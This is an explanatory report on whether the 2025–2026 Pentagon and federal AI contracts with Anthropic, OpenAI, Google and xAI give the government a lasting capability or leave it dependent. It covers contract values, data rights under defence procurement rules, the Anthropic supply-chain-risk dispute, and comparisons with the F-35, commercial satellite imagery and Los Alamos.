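# Do national security contracts with frontier AI labs transfer capability to governments?

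## The deals and the basic terms

Since 2024, US armed forces, intelligence agencies and civilian offices have bought access to advanced AI models from four American companies, usually called labs: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; and xAI, which makes Grok. The best-known purchases date from the summer of 2025, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since that September) signed agreements with all four, each worth up to $200 million. Such a contract may give a government a capability it can keep, or a subscription that ends when the funding stops or the supplier withdraws. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of what a model is and who delivers it.

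### What a model is, and what it takes to run one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance available at the time. The ones the government buys are mostly large language models, which take in text and often images, and write prose or code or operate other software.

Such a model consists mostly of its weights, a list of numbers that determines how it responds to any input. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with those files and suitable computers can run the model, even if they had no part in making it.

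A lab produces the weights by training. It starts from random numbers, feeds the model enormous amounts of text and has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of predictions, it adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the predictions more accurate. Further rounds teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and decline some requests. The weights stay fixed when the finished model runs. The computer passes the user's input through them, produces one token, adds it to the input and repeats.

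Training a model takes far more computation than running it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of training text, and running takes about two per weight for every token the model reads or writes. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text, training takes roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Writing a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴, which is thirty billion times fewer. So an organisation can run a model on a modest number of the right chips, far too few to have trained it, though serving a million people at once still takes a data centre.

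A deployed model also does not improve over time. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), deployed Claude models are static and Anthropic cannot patch them like conventional software. It has to train a new model, which replaces the old one completely. A lab can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further to change its knowledge or behaviour. Labs sell versions trained or configured for government users, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov.

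Much of the military work takes place on classified government networks, which hold secret information and have no connection to the public internet. Labs normally run their models in data centres that customers reach over the internet. That cannot work on a classified network, so someone has to install the model on machines inside it. The government first vets both the company and the computing service. The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 covers information classified up to secret. According to the court, Anthropic waited 18 months for a clearance to support classified projects, and in June 2025 the government approved Claude for work at Levels 4 and 5.

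### The awards of summer 2025

The buyer was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon created in 2022 by merging several AI efforts. In mid-2023 the office started Task Force Lima to study whether generative AI was reliable enough for military use. After almost 18 months, the task force concluded, with reservations, that it was. OpenAI received the first award, in June 2025. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reports that a CDAO official said other frontier companies would follow within weeks. On 14 July the office added Anthropic, Google and xAI on the same terms.

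CDAO (2025) said in its July announcement that the purpose of the contracts was to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". An agentic system can take actions as well as answer questions. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* gives the example of planning a holiday, where a generative model can draft the itinerary but an agent can also book the hotel with the traveller's credit card. In a military workflow, an agent might gather reports, compare them and file a summary, where a staff officer once did each step by hand. The office also described its approach as "commercial-first", meaning it would adapt products the labs already sold rather than commission a military model from scratch.

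Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon had not specified which missions the prototypes would serve. A year later, a freedom-of-information lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, which The Intercept reported on in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The contracts commit the four companies to prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with applications from logistics and intelligence to warfighting.

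The papers also provide for an exchange of knowledge. The labs agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, hold training sessions and join tabletop exercises. In return, they could receive test datasets and briefings on military operations and threats. After a software licence expires, the government still has what its officials learned from the labs, as long as those officials stay. Later amendments added deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions.

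Each award is a prototype other transaction agreement, a flexible type of contract that is exempt from most standard procurement rules, including the standard clauses on intellectual property. Each agreement runs for two years. The Pentagon's first notices gave an estimated completion date of July 2026, which implied a one-year term, but Anthropic described its agreement as a two-year one from the start, and spending records now also show two years.

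### Ceilings and committed money

The $200 million is a ceiling on what the Pentagon can spend under one agreement. The "obligated" amount is what it has legally committed to pay so far. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists a value of $200,000,000 and an obligated amount of $1,999,998 each for Anthropic, Google and xAI (listed as AIQ Phase LLC).

HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal contract data, has an entry for each of the four agreements: *HQ08832590012* for OpenAI, *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic, *HQ08832590013* for Google and *HQ08832590015* for xAI.

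| Lab | Start | End | Ceiling | Committed | Entry last changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 June 2025 | 15 June 2027 | $200 million | $1,999,999 | 31 March 2026 |
| Anthropic | 15 July 2025 | 14 July 2027 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |
| Google | 15 July 2025 | 14 July 2027 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |
| xAI | 15 July 2025 | 14 July 2027 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |

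Together, the commitments come to just under $8 million, about one per cent of the $800 million in ceilings. The commitment to OpenAI grew by one dollar over nine months. When that award first appeared, Breaking Defense contrasted its short schedule with the many Pentagon technology contracts that have huge advertised values but guarantee only a small part of the money. Based on the later figures, the OpenAI award looks much like those contracts.

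Three of the entries stop in August 2025 and may miss later commitments. OpenAI's entry dates from a month after the amendment of 27 February 2026 that extended the company's deal to classified networks. If the Pentagon is paying for that use, the money either runs through other contracts or has not reached the public record. Small agreements can commit more money than the famous ones. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists a one-year OpenAI deal with US Cyber Command, from October 2025, worth $3.5 million and fully committed at the outset.

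A wide gap between committed and potential value has become normal in federal AI contracting. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* put federal AI contracts at $7.2 billion committed against a potential $91.8 billion, or about eight cents on the dollar. In 2022 the figures were $261 million and $355 million, or 74 cents. The headline value of an AI award is therefore a poor guide to how much AI the government has bought. Even the full amount would have been small for the sellers. OpenAI was reporting revenue of $10 billion a year in June 2025, so a fully spent award would have equalled two per cent of its annual revenue.

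### Cloud hosts and integrators

Labs seldom deliver a model to a military user by themselves. A cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google usually supplies the computers that run it, in data centres approved by the government. A contractor known as an integrator, such as the data-analysis firm Palantir, builds the model into software that soldiers and analysts already use. An analyst may use Claude through Palantir's software without ever opening an Anthropic product.

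Claude entered government through Anthropic's work with Palantir and Amazon, announced in late 2024, to supply defence and intelligence agencies (Newsio, *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract*, 2025). The July 2025 award therefore added to an existing supply arrangement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's role in putting models on Pentagon systems is limited to providing the model, either to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. In February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, through Palantir. The other three labs' models were available on unclassified systems.

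A model can be approved for classified systems without being used on them. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* reports that the government had cleared Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI models at the highest level of classification months before OpenAI's award. Yet by Axios' count, Claude was on classified systems in early 2026 and ChatGPT still was not. OpenAI later renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft so that rival cloud companies could sell its models to national security customers, and then made a deal with Amazon, according to a March 2026 wire story on LexisNexis. Google needs no such partner because it makes Gemini and runs its own cloud service, which reached Impact Level 6 in June 2025.

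The Pentagon also has its own platforms for reaching the models. CDAO listed several in 2025, including an Army workspace that runs on Ask Sage's software, the Advana data platform, and the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product for intelligence and targeting. The largest is now GenAI.mil, an internal portal that more than 1.3 million defence personnel had started using by May 2026. It offered Gemini first and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

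A single working tool may depend on a lab for the model, a second company for the computers that run it and a third for the software around it. The Pentagon may have a contract with only one of them, but a problem with any of the three can interrupt the service.

### Main events, 2024 to 2026

- 2024: US defence and intelligence agencies begin using Claude.
- March 2025: The Pentagon begins using Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partner platforms.
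- July 2025: CDAO announces awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, alongside OpenAI's from June.
- August 2025: The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, offers ChatGPT to federal agencies for one dollar each, as GSA (2025) announced on 6 August, and on 12 August Claude for a dollar to all three branches of government, according to GSA (2025).
- 9 January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issues an AI strategy that requires Pentagon AI contracts to permit "any lawful use".
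- 27 February to 3 March 2026: Anthropic refuses to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare; President Donald Trump orders agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designates it a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds.
- 1 May 2026: The Pentagon concludes wider agreements, extending to classified work, with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI and SpaceX (by then xAI's owner), and leaves out Anthropic, as SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reported.
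- 27 August 2026: A federal district court in California rules the designation of Anthropic unlawful.
- 10 September 2026: New civilian pricing replaces the one-dollar model for OpenAI's products, with no licence fee and half-price usage under a multi-year agreement, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026).
- 25 September 2026: A federal appeals court in Washington upholds a parallel designation under a different statute by two votes to one, as Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported; Anthropic asks the full court for a rehearing on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

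## What it would mean for a contract to transfer capability

A government that signs a contract with an AI lab might get the use of a model, a copy of it, or the know-how to build the next one. People call all three "capability," but a contract can deliver some without the others.

### Six things a government might gain

| What the government gains | Test question |
|---|---|
| Access | Can it use the model today? |
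| Custody | Does it hold a copy that runs without the supplier? |
| The power to change the model | Can it retrain the model or alter what the model refuses to do? |
| The power to decide uses | Does it, rather than the supplier, have the last word on what the model may do? |
| The ability to replace the supplier | Could another supplier's model take over before the gap does serious harm? |
| The ability to produce a successor | Could it train the next model itself, to a comparable standard? |

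A government can have one of these without the others. In 2022 Ukraine's armed forces had access to Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, but could not decide where it worked. When SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, chose not to activate it in the area of one Ukrainian operation, Ukraine had no authority to compel him, as Tech Policy Press recounts.

An agency can have custody of a model without access to it. It may have a working copy on its own server but no permission to run it, because the licence has expired or the president has told agencies to stop using that company's products. A customer can also change a model without having custody of it. Labs have offered fine-tuning as an online service, in which the customer alters the model's behaviour but the weights stay in the lab's data centre.

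A contract can also give a government the right to decide how a model is used, yet the model may still refuse. An "any lawful use" clause permits any legal use, but refusals come mostly from training, and a lab may also run filters around the model. The procurement-law scholar Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that OpenAI's Pentagon deal combines an any-lawful-use baseline with the company's own "safety stack" of filters and monitoring. If the filters block something lawful, it is unclear which part of the deal prevails.

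A buyer with accounts at two labs can move its work between them without a copy of either model, provided its software accepts both. A state with enough chips, data and researchers could train its own model even if every lab refused to sell to it. It is much easier to get custody of a model without being able to train one. Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights, and fine-tune it without a government contract, but having the weights does not teach them how to train the next model.

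Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, break control over a model into finer parts. They argue that a state should control which outputs may inform which actions, which model gets each task, when versions change, where refusals apply, what the logs record and who gives final approval. An officer who approves every action may still be choosing from options that a supplier's model has narrowed. Even without meaning harm, the supplier may write limits into the model, update it on its own schedule, or withhold the records that would explain a refusal. Its freedom to withdraw gives it bargaining power even if it never withdraws, and staff may come to expect only what the model will do.

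Their paper reports no experiments and promotes their own system design, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence. But they propose a good test for replacement, which is whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. A state could pass that test and control everything on the checklist but still be unable to train its own model.

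### Holding a capability and controlling a firm

In April 2026, during the war with Iran, the Californian satellite company Planet Labs told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region, after the US government asked all satellite imagery providers to do so (Shakil 2026, Reuters). Planet's email, quoted in the Free Press Journal, described the measure as voluntary. The government could stop the images from circulating without owning the satellites.

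In June 2026 the US government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's frontier models, according to the Hudson Institute. Such controls can keep a model away from foreign users without giving the Pentagon a copy. Chinese law goes further and requires firms to support state objectives, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

Control over a firm works only through the firm, so it weakens if the firm fails, loses its staff or wins in court. It is also better suited to stopping work than to producing it. A company can obey an order to withhold pictures the same day, but it needs willing researchers to train a better model. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, shows how much staff can matter. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on it. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* recounts that Google's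 managers declined to cancel the contract but did not seek the follow-on work.

The government used this kind of power against Anthropic in February 2026. According to Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end the contract, to designate the company a supply chain risk, and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence. Only a state can make the last two threats. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) points out that the Pentagon could simply have ended the agreement or invited new bids.

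Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready if Anthropic told them to stop using it. This suggests officials were not confident they could keep Claude, legally or practically, unless Anthropic agreed or the government forced it to. Despite its great power over Anthropic, the government did not have the company's capability itself.

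### What counts as lasting, and as dependent

A capability counts as lasting if the government could still do the work two years after the supplier stopped cooperating, using its own employees and what it holds, to the standard required at that time. Two years is the length of the agreement Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but without one, any outcome could be called lasting.

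A government depends on a supplier if losing that firm would stop the work or badly degrade it. It depends on the industry if it could continue only by switching to another of the few firms that make frontier models.

Evidence can count against either description. If a government's copy of a model keeps doing useful work long after the lab that made it withdraws, or if government staff train a model themselves, the government is less dependent than it looked. If the work stops when a lab withdraws, or analysts abandon the copy because newer models are much better, the capability did not last. A quick switch from one lab to another would show that the government does not depend on the lab it left, but it could still depend on the industry.

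How capable a model needs to be depends heavily on the task. A model that sorts supply requests may be as useful in two years as it is now, but one that looks for flaws in military software has to keep up with the tools adversaries use to find the same flaws. The same frozen copy of a model could therefore be a lasting capability in one office and nearly worthless in another.

### A fighter, satellite pictures and a weapons laboratory

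The US armed forces own more than 800 F-35 fighters and decide where to send them, so they meet the tests above for access, custody and the power to decide uses. But they often cannot repair the aircraft themselves.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found "vendor lock" in all five weapon programmes it studied for *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025). The report uses the term for reliance on a single supplier because the buyer lacks technical data, such as engineering drawings, or the rights to it. The F-35 has a serious corrosion problem that military mechanics cannot fix without the contractor's support, and there are too few contractor staff to meet the need. The data the programme office receives is often out of date. To see the current version, it has to contract for access to the contractor's own computer systems.

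The US military owns its F-35s but has struggled to keep them ready to fly. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the share of time that a US F-35 could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. Missing data explains only part of the decline, because shortages of spare parts, slow repairs and late software also contributed. But the programme's recovery plan does not solve the data problem, even though it needs about $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through 2031.

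Custody of a model is worth more than custody of a jet in one respect, because a model's weights do not corrode and a government with one copy can make a thousand more. The equivalent of the jet's missing drawings would be the training data, the training code and the engineers' knowledge of what they tried and what failed. Without these, a government can run the model and perhaps fine-tune it, but has little to help it build a better one.

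Buyers can sometimes get technical data late in a programme. The programme for the F/A-18, an older fighter, bought a full technical data package when it ordered its last batch of aircraft, though the manufacturer kept the first right to some of the work, including new parts and critical safety items. Pentagon officials told GAO that such options become scarce once production ends, because a buyer has most leverage early on. The F/A-18 programme also tried for more than a decade without success to get the rights to some radio-frequency cables, and its mechanics took cables from grounded aircraft instead.

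Trope connects the Pentagon's August 2025 guide on intellectual property in AI to similar earlier problems with the C-17 and C-130J transports and the F-22 fighter. The rights the Pentagon usually seeks cover operating and maintaining a system but not upgrading it. That would be a serious gap for AI, because models become outdated much faster than aircraft.

A government that buys commercial satellite imagery pays for access and does not acquire the satellites. In 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, signed imagery contracts with BlackSky, Maxar and Planet. They replaced a 2010 agreement with Maxar alone, under which the office paid about $300 million a year for access to the company's satellites and image archives, according to MeriTalk. Axios' *U.S. spy agency's space company contracts are a sign of big things* (2022) put Maxar's new contract at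 up to $3.24 billion over ten years and BlackSky's at a little over $1 billion.

The government keeps the pictures it has received, much as it keeps a report that an AI model has written, but the companies keep the satellites. The government is less exposed than an ordinary subscriber because it has three suppliers and its own satellites. Chris Scolese, director of the National Reconnaissance Office, described the policy as "buy what we can, build what we must" in *NRO announces largest award of commercial imagery contracts* (2022). Breaking Defense reported that the bought pictures free the government's satellites for the hardest and most sensitive missions. If all three companies withdrew, the office would get fewer pictures, but it would still have a fleet and the experience of building one. Renting frontier AI would be equally safe only if the government had a comparable model to fall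 back on.

A government can keep a capability that a private contractor manages, as the United States does at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Los Alamos is one of 41 federally funded research and development centres, which contractors run for government agencies under long-term agreements. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, explains that this arrangement frees the centres from many federal limits on pay and hiring. The government's 1967 criteria required most or all of a centre's facilities to be federally owned or funded through its contract.

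After a series of safety and security failures, the Department of Energy replaced the company that ran Los Alamos in 2018. The contract required the new operator, Triad National Security, to offer jobs to the existing staff. Leone (2018) reported in *Triad Still on Track to Take Over Los Alamos on Nov. 1* that Triad sent 10,200 offers, and its director expected few people to leave. The Department of Energy (2019) allowed four months for the handover, to keep the workforce stable and the weapons work going. The government changed its supplier but kept the people, the buildings and the ability to produce a successor.

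Even this change of contractor was incomplete, because the University of California belonged to both the outgoing and the incoming teams. Replacing a contractor is also slow. According to Gallo, the department estimated in 2009 that a competition for one of its laboratories took about 18 months of staff time, and found that new contractors had mostly performed no better than the old ones.

By contrast, the AI labs that contract with the Pentagon employ the researchers and own the methods. If the Pentagon drops Anthropic, it cannot require OpenAI to hire Anthropic's staff and continue training Claude.

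### The two arguments

The case that the contracts transfer capability goes like this:

1. The government runs the models on its own classified networks.
2. The suppliers cannot stop them there.
3. The contract terms allow any lawful use.
4. Government staff learn how to apply the models to their work, and they keep that skill.
5. A government with a working model, the freedom to use it and the people to run it has a lasting capability.
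6. So the contracts transfer lasting capability.

Few people seem to defend this whole argument. Hegseth comes closest among officials. In the January 2026 strategy, he required "any lawful use" terms and told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted part of this position when he told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". In Tillipman's reading, the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they remove the risk that a supplier will disable a model mid-operation. These positions all concern who controls a model the military already has, and they do not establish that the military could keep up without the labs.

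The case for continued dependence has more public advocates:

1. The government holds a licensed copy of a model that it could not have made.
2. The copy soon falls behind newer models.
3. Only the labs can make the next one.
4. The government can do without any single lab, but not without all of them.
5. A capability that the government cannot renew without the labs is not lasting.
6. So the government remains a dependent customer.

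The retired general Robert F. Dees argues in Fortune (2026) that America debates permitted uses through contracts with private vendors while China adapts open-source models to military needs. A commentary published by Fox News calls for "sovereign AI capacity inside government", including government ownership of core defence algorithms and a supply of security-cleared AI engineers. Toh and Ayoub (2026) of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, document the Pentagon's growing reliance on a handful of technology firms in *The Business of Military AI*, and question whether the Pentagon can get enough data about proprietary systems to check that they work. A government in that position might have a copy of a model and still need the supplier to explain the model's failures.

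Most of these premises can be true at once. The government can have a copy of a model that no supplier can switch off and use it for anything lawful, yet the copy can still be out of date. Staff can become very good at using Claude or ChatGPT without learning to train a frontier model. The government can also need the labs as a group and still be able to ignore any one lab's objections.

The two arguments conflict at the fifth premise because they define "lasting" differently. In the transfer argument, a capability lasts if nobody can take it away, while in the dependence argument it lasts only if the government can renew it. Either argument can fail the two-year test. The transfer argument fails wherever a two-year-old model is no longer good enough for the job, and the dependence argument fails wherever the old model is still good enough or the government can train an adequate replacement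 itself.

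## What the contracts let the government own and keep

A copy of a model gives the government a lasting capability only if the government can keep it after the contract ends. That depends on the government's data rights, which are its legal rights to use, copy, change and share the software and technical information a contractor delivers. The contractor usually keeps ownership and gives the government a licence. Some licences are so broad that ownership hardly matters, while others allow little more than running the program until a fixed date.

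### The standard rules for military software

The Pentagon's usual terms come from the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds military provisions to the general federal purchasing rules. A contracting officer first determines whether the software is commercial, meaning that the supplier has sold, licensed or offered it to the public. For commercial software, the supplier's ordinary licence is the starting point. Otherwise, the government's rights depend mainly on who paid for development. The main DFARS clause for noncommercial software, *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), has three standard levels of rights, which the table compares with the commercial licence.

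| Rights | When they apply | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | The government paid for all the development | Use, change, copy or publish the software for any purpose, and let anyone else do so |
| Government purpose | The government and the company both paid | Do anything with it inside government, and share it with other companies for government work only; after five years, unless the parties agree otherwise, the rights become unlimited |
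| Restricted | The company paid for all the development | Run it on one computer at a time, keep backups, modify it, and share it with contractors for a few tasks, such as urgent repairs |
| Commercial licence | The company sells the software to the public | Whatever the licence allows |

If the Pentagon and a company split the cost of software that plans fuel deliveries, government purpose rights would let the Pentagon give the code to the company's rival and invite it to bid for the next version. The rival could not sell the software to an airline until the five-year period ended.

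The standard licences for noncommercial software are irrevocable, so a supplier cannot withdraw them after a dispute with the Pentagon. The two sides can negotiate different terms, but the government must get at least restricted rights. A commercial licence has no such minimum and may expire.

Officials have to determine who paid for development at the "lowest practicable level", so different parts of one program can carry different rights. According to Law360's *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights*, the government typically gets unlimited rights in delivered software unless the contractor can show that it paid for the development. The article therefore advises companies to keep records of when and why they wrote each piece of code. A company that overspends on a fixed-price contract gains no extra rights, because officials do not count the extra cost when they determine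 who paid.

The Pentagon replaced the rules around this clause in February 2026 as part of a wider rewrite of procurement law. The new text, the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, keeps the same three levels. Officials are also to acquire only the rights an agency needs and, where practicable, have companies price each software deliverable separately.

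The labs sell their main models to the public, so the commercial licence would usually apply to an ordinary government purchase. Limits on use follow from the government's choice to buy commercial products on commercial terms (Washington Technology, *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, 2026). Many agencies also get AI as an upgrade to office software they already license. They would have to reopen the whole agreement to change the AI terms, so the supplier's terms usually stand.

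Contract terms can make it harder for an agency to build a replacement for a lab's model. OpenAI's terms for government buyers, which the reseller Carahsoft publishes, bar customers from reverse engineering the service and, with some exceptions, from using its output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products. Training a new model on an older model's answers is a common way to reproduce some of the older model's abilities cheaply. An agency could argue that a model for its own staff does not compete with anything OpenAI sells, but it would be taking a legal risk.

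### Why the 2025 agreements are different

None of these defaults applies automatically to the four Pentagon awards of 2025, because they are other transaction agreements, which are exempt. The Pentagon could bargain for a full set of weights with unlimited rights, or it could accept a subscription that gives it nothing to keep. If it doesn't negotiate a licence, it does not get the restricted rights that an ordinary contract would give it by default.

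This freedom is much of the appeal for both sides. A company that has never worked for the military can avoid terms it dislikes, and the Pentagon can try out the company's product quickly. But officials have to anticipate everything they might need later and write it into the agreement.

A prototype agreement can also lead to a much larger purchase. Under section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code, the Pentagon can give the developer of a prototype a production contract without holding a new competition, if it chose the developer competitively and the developer completed the prototype successfully. HigherGov lists OpenAI's 2025 award as made through full and open competition, which suggests that OpenAI could qualify.

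The Pentagon may still invite other bids at that stage. If it does not, it will negotiate only with a company whose model its staff already use. If officials left rights to keep or retrain the model out of the prototype agreement, those rights would probably cost more by then.

### Where the parts of an AI system fit

DFARS defines a computer program as instructions, rules or routines that can make a computer perform an operation. Weights do nothing until a separate program reads them and carries out the arithmetic, so they look more like a computer database, which DFARS excludes from its definition of software. But that definition also covers algorithms and related material that would let someone recreate the software, and a lawyer could argue that weights fall into that category.

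Even when a lab paid for everything, the government's rights to noncommercial weights depend on whether they count as software or technical data. If they are software, the government gets "restricted rights" and can run them on one computer at a time. If they are technical data, it gets "limited rights", which let it copy and modify them throughout the government but mostly not share them outside. Either category would be awkward for a model that runs in a contractor's data centre. National Law Review concludes that the drafters did not design this framework for AI, and lists the ownership of fine-tuned weights among the questions that contractors need to settle.

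The other parts of a system are easier to place:

- **Prompts.** Instructions that government staff write are the government's to keep. A contractor may treat its own standing instructions to the model as a trade secret.
- **Outputs.** The government can normally keep the reports and code a model produces for it, though the supplier's terms may limit what it does with them, as OpenAI's do.
- **Evaluation data.** Test questions and answers that the government supplies remain its own. If a contractor writes them at government expense, the standard rules would generally give the government broad rights in them.
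- **Integration code.** Under the standard rules, the government gets unlimited rights in new code that it pays for in full, such as a connection between a model and a logistics database. An integrator's existing product stays under its commercial licence.

Together these can help an agency a lot when it changes suppliers. If it has good test data, it can check in a few days whether another lab's model does the job. It can also reuse most of its prompts and connections, but it would still need another lab's model.

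### An example: a model tuned at government expense

Suppose a lab has spent $1 billion of its own money on a model that it sells to the public. The Pentagon then pays the lab $2 million to fine-tune the model on 50,000 helicopter maintenance reports, and the tuned model is better at diagnosing faults. When the contract ends, both sides want the tuned model.

Under the standard rules, the lab would probably first argue that the tuned model is still commercial software. Software keeps that status after a "minor modification", which includes any change of a type that suppliers customarily make for commercial customers, and labs do sell fine-tuning to businesses. If the argument succeeds, the lab's licence determines the Pentagon's rights in the model, and the Pentagon may have to stop using it despite having paid to improve it.

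The Pentagon's best reply is that a model rebuilt to handle helicopter faults is a new, noncommercial product that both sides paid for. That would give the Pentagon government purpose rights, so it could keep the tuned model, copy it to any agency and give it to a rival lab for government work. After five years it could publish the weights. The lab would fight this hard, because the Pentagon would have paid $2 million for rights in a model that cost $1 billion.

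The lab could do so by separating what each side paid for. In one common method of fine-tuning, engineers leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on, called an adapter, which they can store in a separate file. For a block of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, or 100 million numbers, the adapter might consist of two thin strips of 160,000 numbers each, together about a third of one per cent of the block's size. The computer multiplies the strips together and adds the result to the original block.

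The government could then have unlimited rights in the adapter but only a commercial licence for the model underneath. It could copy the adapter and give it to anyone, but an adapter works only with the model it was made for. If the licence for that model expired, the Pentagon would have its maintenance reports and an adapter it could not use. The reports would probably be more valuable, because another lab could tune its own model on them.

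The lab keeps every right it has not granted. It could sell the tuned model to a civilian helicopter operator unless the contract or secrecy rules prevented the sale. If the reports were classified, the lab could not take the model off the classified network, and the Pentagon would in practice control where the model went, even without broad rights in it.

The Pentagon can also acquire rights in software that a contractor never delivers, according to Law360. If the tuned weights are still in the lab's data centre when the contract ends, the Pentagon has to obtain them before it can use its right to copy them.

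The 2025 awards differ in that the parties have to settle all these questions in the agreement itself. A short clause could do this by stating who keeps the tuned weights, whether the government may keep running the underlying model, and for how long.

### What the released contracts contain

The Intercept's lawsuit produced the best public evidence on whether the agreements have such a clause. The Intercept reports that all four labs were to exchange briefings and data with the Pentagon and forecast the risks of their coming models. It also reports that the shared contract language anticipates "iterative refinement" of models for areas such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity.

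OpenAI's papers go further than the others because its classified-network amendment of 27 February 2026 places company engineers with military units to help staff install and use the system. OpenAI promised in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that these engineers would have security clearances. They can teach government staff a great deal, but they work for OpenAI and can leave when the contract ends.

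The deliverable most relevant to ownership is titled "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes a version that describes these as models designed for national security uses. That version also includes a phrase about refusals that OpenAI and the Pentagon say was only in a draft. In the February version, the government has blacked out all the text under this heading. The helicopter example also involved refinement at government expense, so the missing text could include the terms that would settle the ownership question.

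The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality when it blacked out the deliverables added later. The February amendment's entire "System Oversight" section is also missing. The papers released for Google and xAI have no section of that name, but The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on those companies' classified work.

There is even some doubt about which documents are final. The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, and a government lawyer at first confirmed that the disputed version was one. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation hours later, then said that the version was not final and that the correct document would follow, but gave no date.

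Neither of The Intercept's reports describes a clause on licences or on who owns a refined model. The material it has published doesn't show whether any lab agreed to deliver weights, whether the Pentagon may keep a refined model after the agreements end in mid-2027, whether it could give that model to a competitor, or whether the agreements provide for follow-on production. Such terms may exist under the redactions, so there is not enough evidence to claim either that these contracts gave the government the models or that they gave it nothing.

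Spending records do not fill the gap. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* explains that other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure on USAspending, the main public database of federal spending. It describes OpenAI's $3.5 million Cyber Command deal as "AI platform training". If that is accurate, the deal paid for teaching people to use AI, and it was larger than the amount committed to OpenAI's better-known award. The command can keep the skills its people learn, but the training does not give it any right to a model.

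### Federal rules on lock-in

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one AI supplier. Its memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, applies to new solicitations from October 2025. Before signing a contract, agencies have to consider how they would change suppliers. The memorandum recommends contract terms on knowledge transfer, clear licensing and pricing, and portability (the ability to move data and models elsewhere). Agencies also have to settle who has rights in their data and in what a supplier makes from it. A supplier may not train its public or commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent.

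These rules would help an agency keep its records and test data when it leaves a supplier. They would help less with moving a closed model, because the lab must still agree to hand over the weights. The memorandum also does not cover AI that agencies buy as part of a national security system, so it leaves out much of the military work in which dependence would do the most harm.

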